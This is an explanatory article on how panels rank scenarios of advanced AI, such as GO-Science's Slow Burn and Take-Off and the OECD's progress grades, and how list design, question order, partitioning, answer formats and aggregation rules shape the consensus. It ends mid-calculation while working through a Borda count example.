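# How expert and lay panels rank scenarios of advanced AI, and how the order of presentation affects their consensus

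## What it means to rank possible futures of AI

To rank AI futures is to put descriptions of how artificial intelligence might develop in order, for instance from most to least likely or from most to least dangerous. Governments, research institutes and forecasting groups write the descriptions, and a panel judges them. The panel may consist of AI researchers, practised forecasters or ordinary citizens. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a typical set from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has five futures. They include Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, and Take-Off, in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and poses severe risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. Many groups that write scenarios, including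 GO-Science, decline to rank them, but others have asked panels to do so and published the rankings.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a short description of one way the future could go, written so that readers can compare it with others. Planners have disagreed about what the word means since the 1960s. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tried to settle the question by tallying the words in 77 published definitions, most of them from one school of planning. In the resulting definition, a scenario is a story about the future, shaped by forces outside its readers' control. It must be possible and free of contradiction, and it must belong to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Words about belonging to a set made up only about a fifth of the tally, but that property matters most for ranking, because people see scenarios together and judge them against each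 other.

A forecast concerns one quantity or one event. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured in hours of skilled human work. The median expert answer was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, so anyone could compare the forecast with a measurement.

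Nobody can score Take-Off that way, because GO-Science built its scenarios from six uncertainties (capability, access to models, security, adoption, lost jobs and international cooperation), and a scenario can turn out right about capability and wrong about jobs. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. Strictly speaking, "which of these will happen?" therefore has no answer. Each panelist has to substitute another question, such as "which of these will the world resemble most?", and two panelists may well choose different ones.

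A scenario also becomes less likely as it gets more detailed. If it makes six independent claims and each has a 70 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all six come true is about 12 per cent. Real claims about AI are more closely linked, so the true figure would be higher, but added detail still lowers the probability. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, an online forecasting textbook, distinguishes forecasts, which aim at a likely outcome, from scenarios, each of which may have a low probability. The scenario ranked most likely can therefore still have less than a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

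### Four criteria

A panel can rank scenarios of advanced AI by plausibility, probability, severity or desirability, so "ranked" is ambiguous unless the criterion is given. A scenario is plausible if a believable chain of causes leads to it from today. Its probability is how likely it is to happen, from 0 to 100 per cent. Its severity is how much harm it would do if it happened, and its desirability is how much a person would want it.

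Plausibility and probability are the easiest to confuse. Five scenarios can all be highly plausible, but if only one of them can happen, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Schools of planning have formed around this difference. Planners in the tradition that grew up at the oil company Shell value plausibility and reason about causes instead of odds, while others start from probable or preferred futures. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think that choosing between the two is no longer useful and want planners to combine them.

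A civil servant could rank three of GO-Science's scenarios in four different orders without contradicting herself. The scenarios are Slow Burn, Take-Off and Augmented Growth, the last of which has labour markets adapting, international standards keeping systems mostly secure and the economy booming. She might find Slow Burn easiest to believe, because she remembers other technologies that stalled, followed by Augmented Growth and then Take-Off. If asked how probable each one is, she might keep Slow Burn first but move Take-Off above Augmented Growth, because Augmented Growth needs several separate things to go right. She might rank Take-Off as the most severe, then Augmented Growth, since even a boom upends many jobs, and then Slow Burn. By desirability, she might put Augmented Growth first, then Slow Burn, then Take-Off.

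Averages from real respondents come apart in the same way. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, had 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public rate one-line scenarios about what AI will do within ten years. Each participant rated 15 scenarios out of a pool of 71, and rated every one of them on likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. These are the experts' average answers to three of them, on a scale from −100 to +100:

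| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | 61 | 65 | −67 |
| is humorous | 44 | −60 | 32 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | 31 | −81 |

Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so small gaps mean little, but these gaps are large, and the order differs between columns. Human extinction ranks well below surveillance in the risk column, perhaps because of the question's wording. The researchers asked how risky the development was for the participant personally, and experts who thought extinction very unlikely may have rated it low risk for that reason. For the value rating, participants had to assume that the development would come true, and extinction came last. An organiser who wants a ranking by severity would do better to ask "how bad would it be if it happened?" than "how risky is it?", because answers to the second question can also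 depend on probability.

Planners have reason to care about how severe a scenario would be, even when it is unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, compares AI to a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. The report recommends treating AI futures the same way. On that view, a ranking by likelihood alone is a poor guide to which futures deserve preparation.

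### Who sits on the panel

Domain experts, here mostly AI researchers, know how the systems work and what their colleagues are trying next, but this knowledge helps less than it might seem with questions about 2040. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed such researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI.

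Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Organisers hope they will be well calibrated, meaning that about one in five of the events they give a 20 per cent chance should happen. They earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions with near deadlines, so their skill may not carry over to a technology decades away.

The public will live with whatever happens and votes on some of it. A researcher is not obviously better than a nurse at judging which futures are desirable. One would expect the researcher to be better at judging which are probable, though Brauner and colleagues cite work in which experts predicted only slightly more accurately than laypeople. Organisers sometimes put the same questions to all three kinds of panel, and the answers often differ widely, both between panels and within them.

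### Consensus ranking and agreement

A consensus ranking is the single order of scenarios that an organiser computes from the individual answers. Agreement is how similar those answers are to one another, and a panel can easily have a consensus ranking with almost no agreement.

Suppose seven people rank slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by likelihood. Six of them each hold a different one of the six possible orders, so every scenario has an average place of 2. The seventh puts slow first, moderate second and rapid third. The averages become 1.86, 2.00 and 2.14, and the consensus ranking is slow, moderate, rapid. Seven people who all held that order would produce the same ranking, so a reader who saw only the ranking could not tell the two panels apart.

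The terms are easy to confuse because researchers in other fields use "consensus" for what this report calls agreement. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81 per cent defined consensus as a percentage of panelists giving the same or similar ratings, generally with a cut-off of 70, 75 or 80 per cent.

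A single ranking also hides how unsure each panelist is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, and the experts' own uncertainty made up the other half.

### The Delphi method

Many organisers question a panel more than once. In the Delphi method, they collect anonymous answers over several rounds and show the panel a summary of its answers between rounds. Dalkey and Helmer of the RAND Corporation described the method in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) as a way to get the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

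Suppose the organisers ask twenty people for the probability of Take-Off by 2030. In the first round, each person answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone the reasons, without names, and a summary of the answers, perhaps a median of 15 per cent with the middle half between 8 and 30. Everyone answers again and may keep or change their number. Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) sets out a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers would invite a panelist who had said 60 to defend or reconsider that answer because it lies outside the middle half. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to people they think are more expert than themselves.

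Organisers can end the rounds after a fixed number, once agreement passes a threshold, or when people stop changing their answers. Of the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 30 per cent used a fixed number of rounds, 23 per cent stopped at consensus and 9 per cent waited for stable answers. The reviewers could not tell what rule nearly half of the studies had used.

Panelists' answers usually converge. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported pronounced convergence from one round to the next in RAND's own trials. Convergence is harder to interpret, because people may have learned from one another's reasons or given way to the majority, or dissenters may have dropped out. In the health studies whose panels did not grow, the final panel was on average 19 per cent smaller than the first.

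### Order, anchors and frames

Panelists also respond to things the organisers never meant to ask about, such as the order of the items or questions. A change in answers that comes only from this order is called an order effect. In the same way, a soup that may taste well seasoned when served first tastes bland after a very salty starter.

Question order can also affect the results of Delphi panels. Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, asked patients and health professionals how important it was for studies to measure each of 68 outcomes of surgery for oesophageal cancer. The researchers randomly gave some participants the questions about quality of life first and the rest the clinical questions first, then applied their rule for keeping items to each group separately. Among patients, 18 of the 68 items passed in one group and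 failed in the other, and among professionals, 20 did. With 31 to 59 people in each group, some of these mismatches would have occurred by chance rather than because of question order.

Anchoring is the shift of a judgement towards a number or example seen beforehand. For instance, shoppers guess that a coat is worth more if they see a crossed-out price of £400 on it. A framing effect is a difference between answers to two logically equivalent wordings of a question, as when shoppers prefer mince labelled "75 per cent lean" to the same mince labelled "25 per cent fat". Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift survey answers about when AI will reach a given level by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of that level stays the same.

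### Why presentation matters so much for AI scenarios

Any survey can suffer from these effects, but surveys about scenarios of advanced AI are unusually prone to them, partly because the scenarios are long. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommendation from futures research that items in a Delphi questionnaire should not exceed 25 words, and a finding that longer and more abstract statements are harder to judge and draw more moderate answers. The two-sentence summaries of GO-Science's five scenarios are 26 to 33 words long, and each scenario also has a full narrative. Long texts encourage readers to satisfice, which means giving the first acceptable answer instead of weighing all the options, so their answers depend on the order of the list.

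The content is unfamiliar too. Most people have a settled view on taxes before a pollster asks, but few have one on whether open AI models will spread faster than security measures can contain them, so they form it while answering, and they may do so quickly. In the study by Brauner and colleagues, the median expert finished in nine and a half minutes. With 15 scenarios and five ratings for each, that leaves less than eight seconds per rating, and the researchers describe the answers as closer to emotional reactions than to considered judgements. Views formed this recently can easily shift when the wording or order of the questions changes. Experts on a Delphi panel should do better, though they too must often judge matters outside their own field.

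Events will also be slow to correct a bad ranking. A panel that ranks futures for 2040 gets no result until 2040, whereas opinion pollsters can check their work against an election every few years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until results are available, the most direct check is to show the same scenarios to comparable people in a different order and see whether the ranking changes. No published experiment appears to have done this with AI scenarios, so the evidence on order has to come from elections, ordinary surveys and health research. Even in health research, where Delphi studies are common, only 2 per cent of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review reported randomising any of their content.

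## How the list of scenarios is drawn up

A panel can only rank the scenarios on its list, so the people who write the list settle part of the result in advance. They decide how many scenarios to include, how extreme the outermost ones are and how much detail to give each. Writers of AI scenarios have mostly used one of three methods. Some combine several uncertainties into stories, some divide a single variable into levels, and some have a panel score the components of possible futures and then use a program to assemble the components into scenarios.

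### Combining critical uncertainties

GO-Science starts from critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly for the future of AI and are hard to predict. For its first set of scenarios, made in 2023 and published in April 2025, it picked five: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each has an axis running between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, and taking one end of each axis gives 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

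Voters who want diversity have reason to drop a likely future that resembles another likely one, and to keep an improbable future that is unlike the others. One of the eight combinations that lost the vote might therefore be more likely than any of the five winners, which matters to anyone who later asks which of the five is most likely.

For its June 2026 scenarios, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and rewrote and renamed all the scenarios.

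| 2023 set | 2026 set | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption down from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1; more about opportunities |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Two scenarios merged; safety at 1, where Knife Edge had 4 |
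| (none) | Augmented Growth | New, for a better balance of risks and opportunities |

Some of these scenarios are quite different from the ones they replaced. For example, progress continues in AI Wild West but slows down in Open Frontier. A panel's ranking of the old set would therefore be of little use for the new one, even where the scenarios correspond. The scores are also rough, since GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in its list of changes.

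### Dividing one variable into grades

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, OECD, 2026) builds four scenarios from a single variable, the pace of progress in the most advanced AI systems. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025 and can quickly do a range of tasks that take a person hours. In Progress Slows, it handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, it does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, and in Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work in general. Hobbs and colleagues drew on published research, extrapolated trends and interviews with nine experts, and an OECD expert group reviewed the result. They also scored each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects,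 and added two variants of each. In one variant of Progress Continues, AI is highly capable on a computer but poor in the physical world.

The grades have a natural order, which makes them easier to rank. Panelists who disagree about the pace of progress can still agree that "slows" lies between "stalls" and "continues", whereas Open Frontier and Augmented Growth have no such order. But the grades leave out almost everything else about the future. When the expert group discussed an early version in March 2025, several members objected that the list was largely linear and omitted governance, economics and geopolitics, according to the OECD's meeting summary (2025). Others answered that scenarios need tight limits to be comparable. The proposed compromise was to write scenarios about capability first and add the other topics later.

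The OECD and GO-Science lists also differ in their lowest grade. On the OECD's list, by Hobbs and colleagues, it is a plateau, while GO-Science's lowest score for capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Someone who expects a plateau can choose it on the OECD's list, but on GO-Science's would have to settle for Slow Burn or Open Frontier and would appear in the published ranking to expect moderate gains. Critics have also objected that a well-known three-scenario list started too high.

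### Scoring the parts and letting a program combine them

In general morphological analysis, the organisers break the future into dimensions, list a few possible conditions for each and look for combinations that fit together. GO-Science used part of this method when it cut 32 combinations to 13. The think tank CFG combined it with expert groups modelled loosely on Delphi to produce scenarios of advanced AI, but did not present this approach as one that others could simply repeat.

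Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, took the method much further. They set up 14 dimensions with three or four conditions each. The dimension for the speed of the transition to advanced AI, for example, had a slow takeoff, two kinds of moderate takeoff and a fast one. Taking one condition from each dimension gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, possible futures. (The researchers count 47 conditions, but that product, like their table of results, has 46.)

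Nobody can rank fifteen million futures, so the panel rated only the conditions. The researchers approached AI companies, universities, risk analysts and online forums about AI safety, and received 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how large its impact would be. They told respondents to judge every condition independently of the others. The program then worked in steps:

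1. It averaged the panel's ratings for each condition.
2. It paired conditions from across the model and averaged their ratings again. An artificial general intelligence, with a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive takeoff, with 0.55, made a pair with a likelihood of 0.53.
3. After the researchers had removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, 1,120 remained. An algorithm called k-means sorted these into groups with similar scores.

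With k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, and the researchers chose four. They matched each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a story around each group. Balancing Act is a slow, decentralised future in which advanced AI arrives after about 2062. In Accelerating Change, companies and blocs of nations compete while institutions fall behind. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, general abilities emerge from many connected systems, and in Emergence, an arms race ends in a fast takeoff before 2042. Emergence ranked as the least likely of the four and the most consequential.

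The method estimates the likelihood of two conditions occurring together by averaging their separate likelihoods, which gives the wrong answer. It put the chance of both an artificial general intelligence and a competitive takeoff at 0.53, but that chance cannot exceed 0.51, the chance of the less likely one. If the two were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. The ratings of single conditions don't work as probabilities either. Respondents gave advanced AI a 42 per cent likelihood of arriving within 20 years, 66 per cent of arriving in 20 to 40 years and 43 per cent of taking longer, which adds up to 151 per cent even though only one of the three can happen. Kilian and colleagues said they wanted to explore possible futures rather than predict them, and such scores may be good enough for sorting conditions into groups. They cannot support a claim that one of the four futures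 is, say, twice as likely as another.

In a related method, cross-impact analysis, a panel supplies the missing information by scoring how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the others. An algorithm then searches for combinations of conditions that support one another. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies this method to energy futures, using panels of simulated experts to agree on the conditions and fill in the scores. This makes a large matrix of scores easy to complete, but a ranking from such a panel would be evidence about the AI model, not about any experts.

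### Whether to rank scenarios at all

The OECD's expert group first planned to rank its scenarios. At the meeting in March 2025, Michael Schönstein, one of the group's chairs, presented a plan to define four mutually exclusive scenarios (plateau, incremental advance, substantial advance and transformative advance) and assess their relative likelihood. Eleven months later, Hobbs and colleagues called all four of their scenario classes plausible but declined to assign probabilities because they considered the future of AI too uncertain. They also no longer treated the scenarios as mutually exclusive, since AI could, for instance, advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau.

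Their text nevertheless gives a rough ranking of the four scenarios. When asked what performance they expected in 2030, the consulted experts described levels that matched two of them, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. They had little confidence in these expectations and disagreed a good deal, and some thought even superintelligence by 2030 was plausible.

Climate researchers had the same dispute 25 years earlier. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, grouped into four families. It gave none of them a probability and asked readers to consider them equally sound. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that governments need to know how likely the worst outcomes are to decide how much to spend on avoiding them. He argued that if experts didn't estimate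 the probabilities, people who knew less would make their own estimates.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They pointed out that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Future emissions also depend on choices people have not yet made. Assigning probabilities would make the scenarios seem more precise than they are, and it would draw attention away from unlikely futures that deserve study because they are dangerous.

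Schneider's worry about readers later proved justified. One very high emissions pathway had no official probability, yet Hausfather and Peters complained in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020) that many researchers had come to treat it as the likely result of doing nothing more about the climate.

On AI, GO-Science sides with Grübler and Nakicenovic. It does not assess likelihood, because it holds that more data and calculation would not settle the matter under uncertainty this deep. It also has a practical reason, which is that its scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for the Take-Off scenario would therefore assume that Britain does nothing new, and panelists who expect new laws would have to set that expectation aside before answering.

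Ranking can still be useful. Officials with five scenarios and a limited budget will weigh them somehow, and a panel's published judgement, including its disagreements, seems better than an unwritten guess. But that holds only if the ranking reflects what panelists believe about AI, and some of it may instead reflect how the writers divided the possibilities into scenarios.

### How splitting a scenario changes its probability

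The probabilities that panelists assign can depend on how the list divides up the possible futures, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. Suppose a panelist knows nothing about AI and gives every option an equal share. On a list of slow, moderate and rapid progress, rapid progress gets 1/3. If the organiser splits rapid progress into "rapid and well controlled" and "rapid and out of control", each of the four options gets 1/4. Rapid progress as a whole then rises to 1/2, although the panelist has learned nothing new.

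Most panelists do know something. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people nevertheless start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. Take a panelist whose own view, free of any list, would be 30 per cent for slow progress, 45 for moderate and 25 for rapid, and whose answers end up halfway between that view and equal shares:

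| Progress | Own view | Answer, list of three | Answer, list of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 31.7% | 27.5% |
| Moderate | 45% | 39.2% | 35.0% |
| Rapid (both kinds together) | 25% | 29.2% | 37.5% |

Splitting rapid progress into two scenarios moves it from last place to first if the organiser adds their probabilities together. If the organiser ranks the four options separately, and the two kinds of rapid progress are equally likely, each has under 19 per cent and they take the bottom two places. Anyone reading such a ranking needs to know whether the two probabilities were combined.

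This can happen with real lists. The IPCC picked six of its scenarios as illustrations, and three of them came from a single family, A1. A panelist who divided probability equally among the four families would give A1 a quarter, but dividing it equally among the six illustrations would give A1 half. In GO-Science's 2023 set, two of the five scenarios dealt with AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The merger into Take-Off left only one, so a panelist who divided probability equally would have cut the probability of such a future from 40 to 20 per cent solely because of an editorial change.

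Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested how strongly people are drawn towards giving each possibility an equal share of the probability, using 603 Americans to repeat experiments from 2003. They asked half the participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, and the other half how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The average answers were 32 and 27 per cent. A question about a job applicant, worded to suggest either two outcomes or ten candidates, produced averages of 60 and 48 per cent, even though participants had some evidence from part of a recommendation letter. In another weather question, equal shares would give a higher probability under the wording that suggested more possibilities, and that wording raised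 the average from 57 to 67 per cent.

The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, and two of the tests showed no clear difference. One asked which of 30 companies' shares would rise most, and the other offered a choice between a smaller, certain payment and a larger, uncertain one. Ding and Feldman also changed the wording of single questions and asked no one to divide 100 per cent among the items on a list, so their figures are only a rough guide to the effect of splitting an AI scenario.

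Expertise and financial stakes do not reliably remove the effect. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found it in market prices set by traders' bets. Caltech's summary of that research, *Psychology Influences Markets*, mentions well-informed traders at large financial institutions and 6.3 million horse-race starts, in which bettors rated long shots more highly when they had fewer rivals. Knowing the subject should still help. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people form such estimates, predicts a stronger pull towards equal shares among people who know less, and experiments support this. Since even the OECD's experts had little confidence in their forecasts for 2030, panels on AI are probably among those more exposed to the effect.

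### Why detail makes a scenario convincing

Scenario writers want readers to see how a future could come about, so they add causes and consequences. Open Frontier describes a slowdown in AI progress, but it also specifies that a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains, computing power runs short, the value of the leading AI companies falls in 2028, and Chinese systems become the standard choice in most of the world. Each added detail can only lower the scenario's probability, but it may well raise a panel's estimate of it.

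Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. About 85 per cent of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

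Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked one group, mostly professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The typical answer was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The second group apparently gave a higher estimate because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

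*The Probabilities of Unique Events* describes a habit that would produce such answers. When people are asked for the chance that two real future events will both happen, they tend to average the two events' separate chances. Someone who gives one event 70 per cent and the other 30 would put the chance of both at about 50, although it cannot be above 30. The same arithmetic applies to the pairs of Kilian and colleagues.

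Some psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer, doubt that people reason as badly as this suggests. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "believable", and people aren't wrong to find a story with a cause more believable than one without. When researchers ask how many out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer respondents make the error. Even if this objection is right, the organiser still has a problem, because a panelist who reads "most likely" as "most believable" has ranked the scenarios by plausibility, and readers will think the ranking is by probability.

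The fallacy distorts a ranking most when some scenarios have better stories than others. GO-Science limits this by giving all five of its scenarios the same sections, one for each uncertainty. An organiser could go further by asking the panel for the probability of the outcome alone, such as AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, before showing it the story.

### Names and middle options

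Panelists who skim a long description may remember little more than the scenario's name. GO-Science's old names hinted strongly at how to feel about the scenarios. AI Disappoints sounds undesirable, and AI on a Knife Edge sounds dangerous. Slow Burn and Take-Off are more neutral. No experiment seems to have measured how much such names affect a ranking of AI scenarios.

Words for amounts cause a different problem, because people interpret them differently. Members of the OECD's expert group wondered how anyone would tell an "incremental" advance from a "substantial" one. Hobbs and colleagues replaced both words and tied the grades to tasks that would take a person hours, days or a month. "Moderate" is especially ambiguous, since it can describe an amount and also imply approval of it, as in "a moderate view". One of the two moderate takeoffs in the survey by Kilian and colleagues was an unexpected,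 rapid rise in capabilities, likely too fast for society to adjust to. Respondents might have rated it differently if it had been called a "disruptive takeoff".

A moderate option usually also sits in the middle of its list, and that position itself attracts people. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people two cameras, and half chose each. When they added a third, much more expensive model, 57 per cent chose the middle one and only 22 per cent the cheapest. Judging a probability differs from buying a camera, but a panelist who is unsure about AI may have similar reasons to avoid the extremes, since the middle answer is easy to defend and cannot be wildly wrong.

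The likelihood ratings in Kilian and colleagues' survey fit this pattern. Six of the 14 dimensions run from less to more: capability, concentration of control, speed of takeoff, years until advanced AI, strength of international governance and strength of corporate safety standards. In all six, an option between the two ends had the highest average rating. The respondents may have believed that moderate outcomes were more likely, or they may have preferred options in the middle of a list, and the survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations. To tell them apart, an organiser would have to extend the list at one end for some panelists, so that the same scenario is in the middle for some and at the edge for others.

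The IPCC's writers settled on four storylines partly because an even number leaves no central case for readers to mistake for the most likely one. The OECD also uses four grades, but its experts' expectations still fell on the inner two. The list is unlikely to have influenced them, since the interviewers asked open questions about performance in 2030. The OECD's writers may instead have placed their grades on either side of what experts already expected. Panelists who suspect this have a sensible reason to choose the middle, because they can infer from its position what the list's writers considered normal.

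## How individual answers are collected and combined into one ranking

After the list of scenarios is ready, the organiser must decide how panelists will evaluate them and how to combine the answers into one ranking. Either decision can change which scenario comes first, even if no panelist changes their mind.

### Answer formats

The most direct format is a full ranking, in which each panelist puts all the scenarios in order. This makes panelists compare every scenario with the others, but it doesn't record how much more likely they think one is than the next. For example, if one panelist gives slow progress a 50 per cent chance, moderate progress 45 and rapid progress 5, and another gives them 36, 33 and 31, both would submit the same ranking, even though the first has nearly ruled out rapid progress and the second considers all three almost equally likely.

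In a rating format, panelists score each scenario separately, for instance from 1 to 7. Ratings show how far apart a panelist places the scenarios, and panelists can say that two are equally likely or that all of them are far-fetched. But panelists don't have to choose between scenarios, so they can score nearly all of them high, and the ranking then depends on tiny differences. They may also use the scale differently, so that a cautious person's 5 means the same as an enthusiast's 7. Ratings of mutually exclusive outcomes can also add up to more than 100 per cent, as they did in the survey by Kilian and colleagues.

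Panelists who divide 100 points among the scenarios can't make that mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the electoral version, cumulative voting, in which voters distribute a fixed number of points among the candidates. This format records the relative distances between scenarios but not the panelist's opinion of the list as a whole. Someone who finds all five of GO-Science's futures far-fetched still has to assign all 100 points, unless the organiser adds a "none of these" option. Equal shares are also an obvious starting point, so partition dependence is probably a bigger problem here than with the other formats.

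In a pairwise comparison, panelists see two scenarios at a time and say which is more likely. This suits long descriptions, because readers only have to keep two of them in mind. The answers don't measure how much more likely one scenario is than the other, and the number of questions grows quickly. With n scenarios there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three scenarios, 10 for five and 45 for ten. A panelist can also contradict herself by putting Slow Burn above Open Frontier, Open Frontier above Take-Off, and Take-Off above Slow Burn. Such a cycle is awkward to analyse, but it shows the organiser that she is unsure, which a full ranking would have hidden.

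In best-worst choice, each panelist picks only the most likely and the least likely scenario. With three scenarios, these two picks give the panelist's complete order. With five, they determine the order within 7 of the 10 possible pairs, leaving the middle three scenarios unordered, and with ten, within only 17 of 45. Organisers with long lists therefore usually show each panelist several small subsets of the list.

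Panelists give their own view in all these formats. In a predicted-vote question, they instead guess what share of a future panel will choose each option.

### A trial of rating against ranking

Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, tested whether rating items instead of ranking them changes the result. They believed theirs was the first experiment to compare the two formats within a Delphi study. Their 36 panelists, 20 patients and 16 clinicians in Quebec, were choosing priorities for how family practices should organise care for heart disease. In the first round, everyone suggested up to five priorities, which produced a list of 41 items under nine themes. The researchers then randomly assigned 18 people to rate every item from 1 to 7 and 18 to rank the items within each theme. In the last round, each group saw its own scores and reasons and reassessed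 only its leading items, which happened to number 16 in both groups.

The two groups chose the same top six priorities, in a slightly different order. Both groups' first priority was feeling that health professionals truly listen. Their rankings diverged from seventh place on. The raters' seventh priority was good cooperation with local pharmacists, and the rankers' was practical help with changing one's lifestyle. Neither item reached the other group's final 16.

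Del Grande and Kaczorowski measured how similar the two orders were using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.811, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.669 to 0.920. Researchers customarily ask for at least 0.8. However, the calculation covers only the 11 items that appeared on both final lists, so disagreement about which items belonged on the lists could not lower the result.

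The panelists found ranking harder than rating. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), the median score was 6 for rating and 4 for ranking. In the last round, ranking took 21 minutes on average and rating took 12, though the times varied so much that the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Five rankers but only one rater dropped out, which could also be chance in groups this small. In the second round, 78 per cent of the raters gave reasons for their assessments, but only 47 per cent of the rankers did. This difference may matter more for a Delphi panel, because it left the rankers with less to learn from one another.

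Only 30 people finished the trial, and no two groups used the same format, so nobody knows how much two groups of raters would have differed. The rankers also had to put one item last in each theme, however important it was. Still, the pattern matches older research on personal values, in which rating and ranking gave similar averages and differed mainly on items of middling importance. The format will therefore probably affect the middle of a list of AI scenarios more than the top. Ranking three to five scenarios should also be easier than ranking 16 items, as the panelists in Quebec had to do.

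Del Grande and Kaczorowski suggest using ratings by default, unless the organiser expects nearly every item to score high. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, the main study in which they embedded their trial, treated ratings and rankings as complementary because ratings separate similar items poorly and rankings treat all gaps between items as equal. An organiser with a short list could ask each panelist to rate the items and then break any ties in their own ratings.

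### Counting first choices, points and majorities

Suppose 100 panelists rank slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by likelihood, and their answers come in three kinds:

| Panelists | Most likely | Second | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | slow | moderate | rapid |
| 35 | rapid | moderate | slow |
| 25 | moderate | rapid | slow |

The simplest rule, plurality, counts only first choices. Slow gets 40, rapid 35 and moderate 25, so the consensus ranking is slow, rapid, moderate. Plurality works even if each panelist has named only one scenario, and it is the right rule for finding which scenario the most people consider most likely. It does not use lower rankings, so the result does not reflect that 60 of the 100 panelists put slow last.

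The Borda count uses every place. With n scenarios, a panelist's first choice gets n − 1 points, the second gets n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The score of a scenario x is

B(x) = (n − 1) × first places + (n − 2) × second places + … + 0 × last places

With three scenarios, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1:

- Moderate: 2 × 25 + 1 × 75 = 125
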